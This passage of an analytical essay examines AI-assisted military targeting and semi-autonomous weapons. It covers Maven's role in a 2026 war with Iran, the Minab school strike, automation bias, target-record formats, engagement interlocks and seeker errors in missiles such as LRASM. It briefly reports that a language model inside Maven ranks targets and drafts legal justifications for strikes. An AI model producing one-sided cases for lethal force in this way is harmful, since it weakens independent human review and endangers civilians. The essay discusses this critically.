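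Kahn and colleagues consider the claim about seconds "likely incorrect", relying on a Washington Post investigation of December 2024. They think Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders were prepared to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. That would clear the reviewers of rubber-stamping, but it would make the commander's choice of confidence level the important decision. When a commander lowers the confidence required to list someone, more names appear and more of them are wrong. The commander makes that choice once for the whole list, without considering any particular person. An analyst who then reviews a name diligently may still have only the system's evidence to go on. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth.

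### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. By 9 April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity (2026).

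Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. According to Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), he added that "the final decision is always made by a human". Little is publicly known about how those humans decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

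Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war in Iraq, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day without breaks, that person would have had about five minutes for each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people presumably reviewed the targets afterwards. But if each reviewer also has five minutes and the same information, extra reviewers won't catch many more errors.

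Military Times reports that Maven also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The draft saves time and may remind an officer of something she would have missed. But she then starts from a finished case for striking, and nobody is assigned to write the case against it.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. A United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence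 Agency information that didn't show the school.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because people had maintained the stale data in Maven. Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had recommended the site, according to a second-hand account in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and the software's role remained unresolved.

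If these accounts are right, the strike did not break the directive's rule on selection, because a person chose the coordinates and the missile flew to them. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that operators and their superiors, not the software, must answer for whether the military uses AI tools lawfully. But an operator who checked the proposal against the same outdated record would have found that the two matched. To catch the error, the operator needed information from another source, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website.

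Minab is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. It is stronger evidence that a human check is only as independent as the information it relies on. The same mistake could have happened with paper files, but Maven may have changed how many such records a headquarters can act on in a day.

### Better tools and better reviews

The case for these systems is strongest when they are compared with people working unaided. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) acknowledges that AI can improve awareness of the battlefield, share information in real time and support better-informed decisions, though it also describes significant risks. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.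 Tired people misread images and miscopy coordinates, and a system that compares several sources could detect discrepancies that no single analyst would see.

It is doubtful so far that this has made strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. She found that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase doesn't show that Maven was the cause, since commanders may also have changed how often or whom they struck. But it counts against the claim that the benefits are already visible.

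Much depends on how a military uses the time the software saves. A staff that used to need an hour to prepare a target and now needs five minutes could spend the other 55 checking it or preparing eleven more. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Sandboxx credits Maven with 1,000 nominations an hour. At that rate, spending ten minutes on each would take 167 reviewers working without a pause.

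Horowitz worries most about senior leaders. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that procedures, training and incentives apply to soldiers in the field but not necessarily to their leaders, who may know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much. A commander who has already accepted the software's assessment of the battle is unlikely to want a junior officer to slow things down.

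Some design changes would probably help. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective measures against automation bias make people examine the software's output critically and verify it independently. Explanations alone may increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. So a screen that displays "launcher, because of its shape and location" may be worse than one that shows the original image, its date, and the 0.3 chance that the object is a lorry.

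The order in which the operator sees the image and the software's label probably matters as well. If she records what she thinks the image shows before she sees the label, she is in roughly the position of the West Point cadets, who mostly kept to their own answers when the algorithm was wrong. This would be too slow for defence against incoming missiles, but there is usually time for it when the target is a building.

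She could also record a reason for each approval, citing at least one piece of evidence from outside the proposal. An operator could paste the same reason every time, so someone would have to check a sample. If each reason took a minute to write, 1,000 targets would take almost 17 hours, or about 50 minutes each for a staff of 20, and finding the evidence would take longer.

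## How a selection is recorded, authorised and enforced

A target record is the stored data that describe the target an operator has selected, in a form the weapon's software can check. Directive 3000.09 does not mention target records, and the simplest weapons work without them. The Wren torpedo, for example, just steered towards noise. But a weapon that searches for some time after launch, or receives its target in flight, must store the operator's choice in order to follow it.

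### What a target record holds

The formats used inside particular missiles are mostly not public, but a public message format, Cursor on Target, gives a fair idea of what they contain. The US military developed it after September 2001 to let different systems exchange short messages about what is where, and when. Welsh writes in *Cursor on Target meeting imparts info and updates* that typical messages cover troop positions and targeting information. More than 300 systems use the format, according to MITRE's *After Action Report* on a users' meeting. The *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide* (Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues, 2009) lists twelve required fields and includes a sample message about a hostile military aircraft.

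| What a weapon would need | Field in the format | Content of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is | Type | Hostile military aircraft |
| Which one it is | Unique name | J-01334 |
| Where it was | Latitude, longitude, height | A point, to seven decimal places of a degree |
| How uncertain the position is | Circular and linear error | 45.3 metres horizontally, 99.5 metres vertically |
| How a sensor or person fixed the position | "How" | Missing |
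| How old the information is | Time of the message | 5 April 2005, 11:43:38 |
| When it lapses | "Stale" time | Two minutes later |
| Who selected it | No required field | Nothing |

Seven decimal places of latitude give a position to about a centimetre, which is far more precise than an error of 45 metres justifies. Kristan and colleagues define the horizontal error as either one standard deviation or an area around the point, and a weapon would have to treat the two very differently. If 45.3 metres is the standard deviation in each direction and the errors are normally distributed, the aircraft had only a 39% chance of being within 45.3 metres of the point. A circle with a 95% chance of containing the aircraft would need a radius of 111 metres.

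The sample also omits the "how" field, although the list requires it. A missing field like this is tolerable on a map display, but a weapon should reject the record.

The time field records when a system generated the message, which may be long after anyone saw the object. Copying old coordinates into a new message gives them a new time. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) suggests attaching a time stamp to the sensor data as part of target selection.

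The sample's position expires after two minutes, the time an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes to cover 30 kilometres. The selection needs a separate expiry time, because a frigate may remain a lawful target all day even if its last reported position is useless within the hour. A lorry parked at a known spot may be a lawful target only while soldiers are loading it.

The required fields don't identify the person who chose the target, and an optional extension lists only the systems that have handled the message. This is reasonable in a format for sharing positions, where "hostile" is a description and nobody has yet decided to attack. A weapon that treated such a message as a selection would attack everything marked hostile on the map. A target record therefore also needs to name the operator who selected the target, any commander who approved the selection, and the weapons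 that may act on it.

### Who may select, and how a weapon can check

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom military units may use force. Under them, a commander might let a junior officer select tanks at the front but select any targets in a city herself. The Department of Defense directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, the law of war and the weapon's safety rules.

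An operator can therefore be authorised to select one target but not the next. Software can check some of the limits on that authority, such as a list of names, a boundary on a map or a time window. It can't check whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm, so a person has to decide that before the selection is recorded.

The safety guide separates the person who controls an unmanned system from the commander who authorises that control and can withdraw it. In one example, the controller mistakenly asks for permission to fire on friendly forces, and the commander, who recognises them, refuses. A weapon could enforce this arrangement by accepting only selection records that carry both people's approval.

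The guide uses the term "control entity" for whatever is in control, whether a person or software. It describes checkpoints at which a control entity, "whether operator or software", approves the planned behaviour of a semi-autonomous system. Under the directive, approval by software would be acceptable only if an operator had already selected the target. The guide largely meets this condition by separately recommending that autonomy engage only targets "predefined by an authorized human". It dates from August 2021, when the 2012 directive still applied, and it is advisory. A programme that departs from a recommendation should document its reasons and have the appropriate official accept any added risk.

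It is harder to establish how the current targeting rules describe the human's role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The latest public edition was from 2018. According to the report, the revision describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages others in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If software initiated an attack while a person only watched, nobody could truthfully fill in the record's entry for who selected the target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

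A weapon must also check that a record came from the person it names. The usual method is a digital signature. The operator's console uses a secret key to compute a short code from the whole record, and the weapon checks that code with a matching key. The check fails if anyone changes even one digit on the way. Raising the first decimal digit of the sample's latitude by one, for example, would move the aim point 11 kilometres.

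Signatures complicate message forwarding on military networks. The router that Kristan and colleagues describe can modify messages and store copies for a user to send again. If it reformats a signed record, the original signature no longer matches. The weapon must then either reject the record or accept the router's own signature, which would make the router as sensitive as the operator's console. A stored copy still has a valid signature when the order is a day old, but serial numbers and expiry times let the weapon recognise old orders. The Department of Defense guide recommends considering a period of validity for every safety-significant command and a limit on how long undelivered messages remain valid.

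A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. If the operator leaves her console unlocked, anyone who sits down at it can make valid selections. The guide recommends that firing require two messages, one to arm and one to fire, each triggered by a separate action and received in that order. Each weapon should also have its own identifier and respond only to commands that contain it. These measures protect well against accidental commands and commands sent to the wrong drone, but less well against an intruder, who can perform both actions.

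### The engagement condition

With such records, a designer can write the restriction as a condition that software can test. The weapon may engage object *x* at time *t* only if it holds a record that was made by an authorised operator, has not expired or been cancelled by *t*, covers the location of *x*, and matches *x* to at least a set threshold.

A target must meet all the conditions in a single record. Suppose a drone holds one record for a missile launcher in a northern valley, valid until noon, and another for a radar in a southern valley, valid until evening. In the afternoon it finds a launcher in the southern valley. If the software lets different records satisfy different conditions, it will accept this launcher even though nobody selected it, because its type matches the first record and its place and time match the second.

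The weapon remains semi-autonomous because only an authorised person may write a selection record. Without this requirement, a Harpy could write a record for every radar it detected, using the radar's exact position and signature, and each radar would then match its record perfectly. An enemy could also control the weapon by inserting a record.

An operator needs to be able to cancel a selection after learning of a change, such as the surrender of a frigate's crew, but the order may not reach a weapon that has lost contact. An expiry time cancels the selection in advance, which covers changes that nobody notices or can report. Without one, a drone that returns unused on Monday could take off on Thursday with Monday's targets still in memory, including a lorry that has since switched from carrying ammunition to carrying refugees.

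If the record doesn't limit where the weapon may attack, a good match anywhere is enough for it to do so. Several navies may sail frigates of the same class, so a missile with a picture of one could attack a neutral country's ship in another sea. The permitted area also has to allow for the target's movement. A ship at 30 knots travels almost two kilometres in two minutes, so an area based only on the original 45-metre error would soon exclude the real target.

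If the weapon did not have to match what it detects to the selected target, it would strike whatever occupied the area. That is acceptable for a bunker, which does not move, but a frigate may have left the quay and a ferry taken its place. Raising the threshold for a match makes the weapon accept fewer lookalikes but pass over its real target more often.

The condition is a minimum, because a recorded selection permits an attack but does not require one. A commander may still call off a strike on a correctly recorded target, for example if children have walked into the street.

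### Errors that pass every check

The record of a selection can be correct in every detail even when the operator has selected the wrong building. If press accounts of the Minab school strike are right, a check of signature, expiry and place would have found no error, because the mistake was in what people believed about the building.

The condition also can't establish that *x* is the selected object. Cursor on Target gives the aircraft the unique name J-01334, but that name exists only in databases. It helps a system connect one report with another. The weapon still has to use position and appearance to link the report to an object in the sky.

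At any moment, a record therefore allows the weapon to attack any object in the permitted area that matches well enough, and nothing else. The condition guarantees an attack on the operator's choice only if no other object qualifies. A smaller area, a shorter period and a higher threshold help to reduce the number of objects that qualify, but if two sister ships are sailing side by side, both may still do so.

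### What the operator has to see

The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

Suppose software marks a vehicle as a launcher and shows a button marked "Confirm". The operator may press it to agree that the vehicle is a launcher, while the software stores her answer as a selection for attack. The 2023 definition of selection makes this confusion easier. A better screen would have one button for agreeing with the label and another, marked "Select for attack", for creating the record. It would then show her the area and expiry time she was about to approve.

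The operator most needs feedback on status after she gives an order. The guide recommends that an unmanned system report both its actual status and its commanded status. If she cancels a target and the screen reads only "cancelled", she can't tell whether the weapon has deleted the record or her console has just sent the request. She also needs to see which selections the weapon still holds, particularly if she has taken over from another operator. The guide advises that the outgoing operator keep control until the incoming one has confirmed receipt of all the data needed to operate the system.

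Clear activation procedures matter to the restriction because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon concerns what it is intended to engage "once activated". If a crew can't tell whether the search function is on, it doesn't know whether an old record could still lead to an attack.

### Testing the states and the changes between them

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review but must still meet the directive's testing rules. Those rules rely on two engineering concepts. An operating state is one or more variables that reflect the system's status, and a state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. The matrix for a simple, hypothetical missile might look like this.

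| From | To safe | To searching | To matched | To attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Operator activates it with a valid record | Never | Never |
| Searching | Record lapses, or operator deactivates it | – | An object passes every check | Never |
| Matched | Record lapses, or operator deactivates it | It loses the match | – | The object passes every check again |
| Attacking | Record lapses, if the missile can still break off | Never | Never | – |

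Testers have to try to provoke the forbidden moves as well as confirm the permitted ones. If a software update lets a missile turn round and search again after missing a ship, a forbidden move becomes a permitted one, and the missile could then attack another ship nearby. The directive provides for further testing of each new or revised state and says that changes to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides when these provisions apply.

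The work of testing grows quickly with complexity. Ten states have 90 possible moves between them, and an eleventh state adds 20 more. A weapon whose status consists of 20 separate yes-or-no variables has over a million possible states, too many to flight-test individually. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible.

It also requires tests to show that the algorithms of weapons using AI "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid reprogramming helps when an enemy changes its camouflage, but it can also change what the weapon accepts as a match. For example, replacing a missile's library of target images can change which ships it attacks, even if the code stays the same.

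Recent Pentagon policies differ on how much review such changes need. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. People must review and approve any such change to a safety-critical function, and the code must undergo review and security testing at least similar to that for code written by people. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports a department announcement that the services will not repeat a counter-drone weapon's safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Whether a new image library requires another review therefore depends partly on whether officials consider it material.

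A weapon that passes tests under normal conditions can still fail if an enemy alters it. The directive requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. Anti-tamper measures make it hard to open a device and extract or change its contents. For the engagement condition, they have to protect the keys, the records, the clock that determines expiry and the program that performs the checks. If every drone of a model used the same secret key to verify orders, an enemy who extracted it from one wreck could forge orders for all the others. The guide recommends storing safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use. This catches accidental corruption, but not an attacker who changes every copy.

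### Interlock against procedure

A weapon can have an interlock, a mechanism that blocks the attack unless the engagement condition holds, just as a microwave oven won't run with its door open. Alternatively, the crew can follow a procedure in which they check the target, the time and the area themselves.

According to the guide, the Pentagon's system safety standard ranks ways of reducing a hazard by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard through design comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce it, built-in safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Crews skip steps when they are tired, hurried or under fire. If they skipped a check in one of every 200 attacks, a campaign the size of the one in Iran, with 13,000 targets, would include 65 attacks without that check.

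An interlock is also easier to test than the rest of the weapon, if designers keep it small and separate. The guide recommends isolating safety-significant software from functions whose behaviour is hard to predict. The engagement condition has five yes-or-no inputs: authorised, not cancelled, not expired, in the right place, and matching. Only one of their 32 combinations permits an attack, and testers can try them all. They cannot test the image-recognition software that supplies the last input exhaustively in this way, and the interlock cannot check whether a "yes" from that software is correct.

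A mistake in an interlock can be worse than a crew's mistake in following a procedure because it is present in every weapon with the same software. If a programmer confuses local time with universal time, every selection in a fleet could remain valid for several hours too long. The guide therefore recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch on its own.

The directive does not require an interlock. For fire-and-forget missiles it relies on the crew's tactics, which belong to the weakest category of safeguard in the department's own safety standard. This is because a missile that can't tell two hulls apart can't enforce the crew's choice between them, so the crew have to choose a moment when only one is there.

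Where an interlock is possible, it will sometimes block an attack that everyone wants. The frigate may leave the permitted area a minute before the missile arrives, or the only officer whose key the weapon accepts may be dead. An enemy who learns the rules can also exploit them, for instance by changing a ship's outline so that it no longer matches. The directive addresses excessive caution by stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

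Commanders can regain flexibility by setting a long expiry time, a wide area and a low threshold, but the interlock would then permit almost any engagement. With an emergency override instead, only procedure would enforce the restriction in the hurried situations where crews make most mistakes. A safer compromise is to let the operator quickly renew or widen a selection by signing a new record. This keeps the decision with the operator, but it works only while she can communicate with the weapon.

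## How the weapon finds the selected target again

A target record holds a description of the frigate and its last known position, but the missile still has to find the frigate. How reliably it can do so depends largely on when its seeker locks on, meaning it settles on one object and starts to follow it.

### Locking on before launch and after it

With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already following the target while the weapon is still on the aircraft. If the cockpit display shows what the seeker has locked onto, the pilot can compare it with the vehicle she chose and hold her fire if they differ. After launch the seeker keeps following the same object, so it doesn't have to find it again unless it loses track of it. This can happen when a lorry passes behind a building, and the seeker may then pick up a different lorry on the far side.

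For this check, the pilot has to bring the seeker within range of the target, which may put her within range of its defences. Locking on later lets her stay out of their range. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), an announcement from the Pentagon's research agency, explains that crews attacking a particular warship from beyond the reach of its defences may need several missiles, or help from radar planes and satellites that aren't always available.

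With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds its target only in flight, and there may be nobody who sees what it has locked onto. Gubrud points out that many seekers are out of range of their targets at launch and so must acquire them later without help. He thinks the directive implicitly acknowledges that such weapons are autonomous in practice by exempting them from senior review as "semi-autonomous".

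Some weapons find the target after launch with a person still watching. Just Security reports that human operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only for the final dive. The chief executive of the American company Anduril said in 2023 that the operator of its Altius drones makes the final decision after the drone has identified a potential target. In both cases, the human check comes after the search, so the operator can catch a mistaken identification. This requires a working radio link and enough time for the operator to look at an image.

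### What the directive accepts instead of a check

The directive requires only that the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that no unselected targets are in the acquisition basket, the area the seeker searches when it switches on. It doesn't require anyone to see the seeker lock on, or the missile to verify that it has locked onto the selected target. The 2012 text, which CSIS quotes, had almost the same clause, so the department has accepted this arrangement from the start.

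It is a large concession, because if the crew is wrong about what is there, the missile may be unable to detect the mistake.

The word "maximize" doesn't set a minimum. A crew that picks the best available moment has arguably maximized the probability, even if it is just 60%. Commanders have to decide whether 60% is good enough, using the law of war and their rules of engagement, and the answer presumably differs between an empty ocean and a shipping lane.

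The word "targets" is also ambiguous, and is more sensibly read as covering everything the seeker might attack. If the basket contains the enemy frigate and ten fishing boats that the seeker might mistake for it, a literal reading would count only the frigate, because nobody would ordinarily call the fishing boats targets. The Department of Defense glossary indirectly supports the broader reading, because its definition of an unintended engagement covers force against any persons or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target.

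This arrangement failed in 1988, when the US Navy test-fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile and it mistook an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the test range for its target. The missile had no warhead, but it hit the freighter's bridge and killed a crew member, according to Gulf News' *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Planning failed to prevent the accident even on a test range, which should be close to the best case for such a safeguard because the navy chooses the place, the time and the target.

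### How quickly a basket fills with lookalikes

Suppose a drone's camera finds a lorry carrying ammunition, an operator selects it, and the drone flies home. The lorry drives at 30 kilometres per hour, the same speed as the scattered tanks, so after 20 minutes it too could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres.

Suppose also that each 100 square kilometres contains, on average, one other vehicle that the seeker can't distinguish from the lorry. The circle then contains an average of 3.14 lookalikes. If they are scattered independently and at random, the chance that the circle contains none is exp(−3.14), or about 4%. After two minutes, the circle would have a radius of 1 kilometre and an area of 3.14 square kilometres, and the chance of no lookalikes would be exp(−0.0314), or about 97%.

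| Age of the last known position | Area the lorry could have reached | Average number of lookalikes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 sq km | 0.008 | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 3.1 sq km | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5 minutes | 20 sq km | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 minutes | 79 sq km | 0.8 | 46% |
| 20 minutes | 314 sq km | 3.1 | 4% |

The chance falls quickly because the area grows with the square of the time, and the chance that the area is empty falls exponentially as the area grows. A commander who required a 95% chance could use a position up to about two and a half minutes old. For a 99% chance, the position could be at most a little over a minute old.

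These figures are the chances that the lorry has no lookalikes around it, which differ from the chances of hitting it. If the seeker picks at random among all the vehicles that look right, it hits the selected lorry about 30% of the time when the position is 20 minutes old and about 98% of the time when the position is two minutes old. Even with a two-minute-old position, about 16 of every 1,000 attacks would hit the wrong vehicle.

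Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. The lorry probably didn't drive at full speed in a straight line, and it can't have crossed a lake, so the real search area may be smaller. Other assumptions are optimistic. The drone's first position won't be exact, and vehicles don't scatter at random. An ammunition lorry often travels with others like it, which puts the nearest lookalike much closer than the average suggests.

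The density of lookalikes matters as much as the area. In a desert with one lookalike per 10,000 square kilometres, there is a 97% chance that the search area contains none, even when the position is 20 minutes old. In a town with one per square kilometre, the chance is only 4% when the position is two minutes old. A safe time limit therefore depends on where the weapon is used.

A crew might try to improve the odds by setting the seeker to search a smaller area. Suppose the position is 20 minutes old but the seeker searches only the inner circle, which has a radius of 1 kilometre. There is again a 97% chance that this circle contains no lookalikes. However, if the lorry is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, there is only a 1% chance that it is still in the inner one. The missile will usually find nothing, and about three-quarters of the vehicles it does find to attack will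 be the wrong ones.

These tactics still score 97% on the directive's measure, because an empty basket contains no unselected targets. The measure is only useful if the crew also has good reason to think that the target is in the basket. A crew that has lost track of the lorry can't meet that condition by searching a smaller area.

Better tracking fixes this. In the calculation, the chance depends on how old the last position is when the seeker switches on, not on how long ago the operator selected the target. If the drone stays overhead and sends the missile a new position two minutes before the seeker switches on, the chance rises from 4% back to 97%. In a roughly similar test of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, a B-1B bomber sent the missile updates on its target during the flight, and the missile then switched to autonomous guidance and found the ship, Air & Space Forces Magazine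 reports.

But the tracker has to follow the right vehicle. If two similar lorries meet at a junction and the drone's software confuses them, the missile will receive a current, precise position for the wrong lorry.

### Recognising a type and recognising an individual

A designer can instead reduce the number of things in the basket that count as lookalikes. If the target is a lorry and the seeker can tell lorries from buses, buses no longer count as lookalikes. If it can tell one model of lorry from another, only lorries of the same model count. If it could recognise the one lorry that the operator chose, there would be no lookalikes, and the size of the basket would hardly matter.

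The last step, recognising an individual vehicle, is much harder than the others. To recognise a type, the seeker compares an object with stored examples, looking for the features that all lorries of that model share. To recognise one particular lorry, it needs a feature that the others lack, such as a dent or an unusual load. Someone must have recorded that feature before launch, and it must still be there and be visible to the missile's own sensor. A drone's daylight picture from above may show a dented roof that a heat-sensing seeker can't detect as it approaches from the side at night.

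Suppose a seeker accepts 90% of vehicles of the right model and 5% of all others, and its basket contains the selected lorry, another of the same model and ten other vehicles. On average, the seeker will accept 2.3 vehicles, and the selected lorry accounts for only 0.9 of them. The other lorry of that model accounts for another 0.9, and the ten other vehicles for 0.5 in total.

This seeker recognises the right model 90% of the time and rejects 95% of everything else, but neither figure measures whether it can tell the selected lorry from another of the same model. A test of that ability would have to put the selected vehicle beside others of the same model and count how often the seeker picked the right one.

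Type recognition may be enough if the operator has selected a group. If she wants to destroy all ten tanks in a formation, it doesn't matter which tank each missile hits. The missiles only need to distinguish those tanks from everything else in the basket, and type recognition will do this as long as the basket contains no other tanks of that model.

### Recognition outside test conditions

A seeker that works well in testing may do worse in other conditions. Gubrud notes that the signals a missile receives from a ship vary with the angle of approach, and that weather and enemy countermeasures can degrade them. CSIS adds that a machine-learning model can perform worse when its operating environment changes and nobody quickly retrains it on new data.

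In the lorry example, suppose that snow cuts the seeker's acceptance of the right model from 90% to 60% and raises its acceptance of other vehicles from 5% to 15%. The average number of vehicles that pass rises from 2.3 to 2.7, but the selected lorry now accounts for only 0.6 of them, and more than half aren't even the right model. The figures are invented, but they show why a modest loss of accuracy matters so much in a crowded basket, because even a small error rate applies to every extra vehicle.

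The basket may contain decoys that the crew didn't know about when it planned the attack. The directive's glossary lists decoys among the causes of a "failure", along with jamming, false signals and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A missile that hits a decoy has therefore failed, but it remains semi-autonomous. The strike wastes a missile, and it may also kill people if the decoy stands beside a house.

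Camouflage can make a missile pass over its real target. If the missile goes on searching, the best remaining match may be something that nobody selected. When the basket contains the target and one lookalike, a missile that picks at random has an even chance of choosing the target, but if camouflage hides the target, the missile has no chance of choosing it and may still attack the lookalike.

Firing several missiles together gives limited protection against these errors, because whatever misleads one missile will probably mislead the others. They presumably carry the same software and stored images, and they approach the same scene. In March 2024 the US Navy fired four LRASMs together at one moving target. If each missile in such a salvo had a 10% chance of mistaking a merchant ship for the target, and the errors were independent, all four would make the mistake in one salvo out of 10,000.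 If the errors had a shared cause, the figure could be closer to one in ten.

The directive requires testing to give confidence that weapons function in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The LRASM programme shows how hard such testing is with live missiles. In about 2020, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, recommended that the Navy stress LRASM 1.1, the final version of the missile, under all expected operational conditions, according to an earlier edition of its *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*.

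The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* says that all the live firings so far took place under "benign environmental and threat conditions". The firings showed that LRASM 1.1 could hit its target in those conditions, but DOT&E didn't have enough data to judge whether the missile would be effective in combat. The Navy had fielded it in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began.

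The Navy relied on computer simulation for more realistic conditions, which are impractical to stage in every live test. But a simulated seeker is useful only if it makes the same mistakes as the real one, and testers need live results to check that. This is partly why DOT&E asked for more realistic live tests. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E had reported that the programme's simulation goals were at risk because the radio-frequency sensor, which identifies the target ship, was difficult to model correctly.

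The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) reports that LRASM 1.1 was still in initial operational testing in June 2026. DOT&E planned to put its assessment of the missile's effectiveness in a classified report, so the missile's error rate against decoys, in bad weather or in crowded water is unlikely to be published.

### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

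Lockheed Martin builds LRASM for the US Navy and Air Force to attack ships from far away. According to DOT&E's 2017 description, an aircraft launches the missile against a particular ship and gives it an initial cue to the ship's location. The missile flies towards the cue until its radio-frequency sensor identifies and locates the ship. It then closes in until an infrared seeker, which senses heat, can track the ship and steer the missile to a chosen point on it.

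So the crew decides which ship to attack and roughly where to look, and the missile has to identify that ship. The later DOT&E report mentions a "threat target library", which fits Gubrud's description of a missile that checks ships against a database. The details are secret.

Official descriptions use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" fairly loosely. DARPA announced in 2013 that the programme aimed to develop an "autonomous" missile. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM* describes the finished product as "navigating semi-autonomously to the target". Readers cannot tell from either phrase how the directive classifies the missile, because both can refer to guidance, which does not affect the classification.

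Much of the public argument goes back to the missile's first flight, on 27 August 2013. In DARPA's account, a B-1 bomber released the missile off southern California, and it followed a planned route for about half the distance. It then switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, unmanned 260-foot ship, and hit it at the intended spot. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), in the New York Times, gave a more alarming account, in which the missile cut off communication with its operators halfway and "decided which of three ships to attack". DARPA's announcement mentions only one ship.

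Both accounts could be accurate. If the crew assigned the 260-foot ship and the missile rejected the other two, it found a target that people had selected. If the missile instead carried a description of acceptable ships and took the best match, people had selected only a class. One test is whether the missile would have attacked another ship if the assigned one had been absent. A missile looking for one ship should not, while a missile looking for a class should if the other ship fits the description.

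Gulf News reports that DARPA and Lockheed declined to explain how the missile decides on targets because the information was classified. Gubrud disputed the Pentagon's description of the missile as semi-autonomous because it would search for the enemy fleet on its own. He later called for a ban on such weapons. Scharre, who generally defends smarter weapons, was more cautious and said, "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line."

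*Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys aircraft and missiles, helps to explain why. It describes guidance software that can use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". The words "specific targets" fit the semi-autonomous category well, but a less precise cue means a larger basket, so the crew has less reason to be confident that the selected ship is the only one in it.

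A missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres after its last update. In that time, the target ship can travel 18.5 kilometres in any direction at 30 knots, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,080 square kilometres. If there is one similar-looking ship per 10,000 square kilometres, the chance that none of them is in that area is about 90%. In a busy strait with one per 1,000 square kilometres, the chance is about 34%.

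In the strait, the missile has to single out the selected target with its own recognition software, because good tactics can't do the job described in the directive's lock-on-after-launch clause. LRASM may still be semi-autonomous, because the clause is an example and the main definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage. It may also be safer than a simpler missile, which might attack the first large ship it found. But its crews rely on software that the public can't check for performance in crowded water, and its live tests up to 2024 took place in easy conditions.

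The next version, LRASM C-3, has a longer range, which gives the target more time to move before the missile arrives, but its beyond-line-of-sight communications could send the missile fresher target positions in flight. The Navy scheduled the C-3's first operational use for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

### Brimstone

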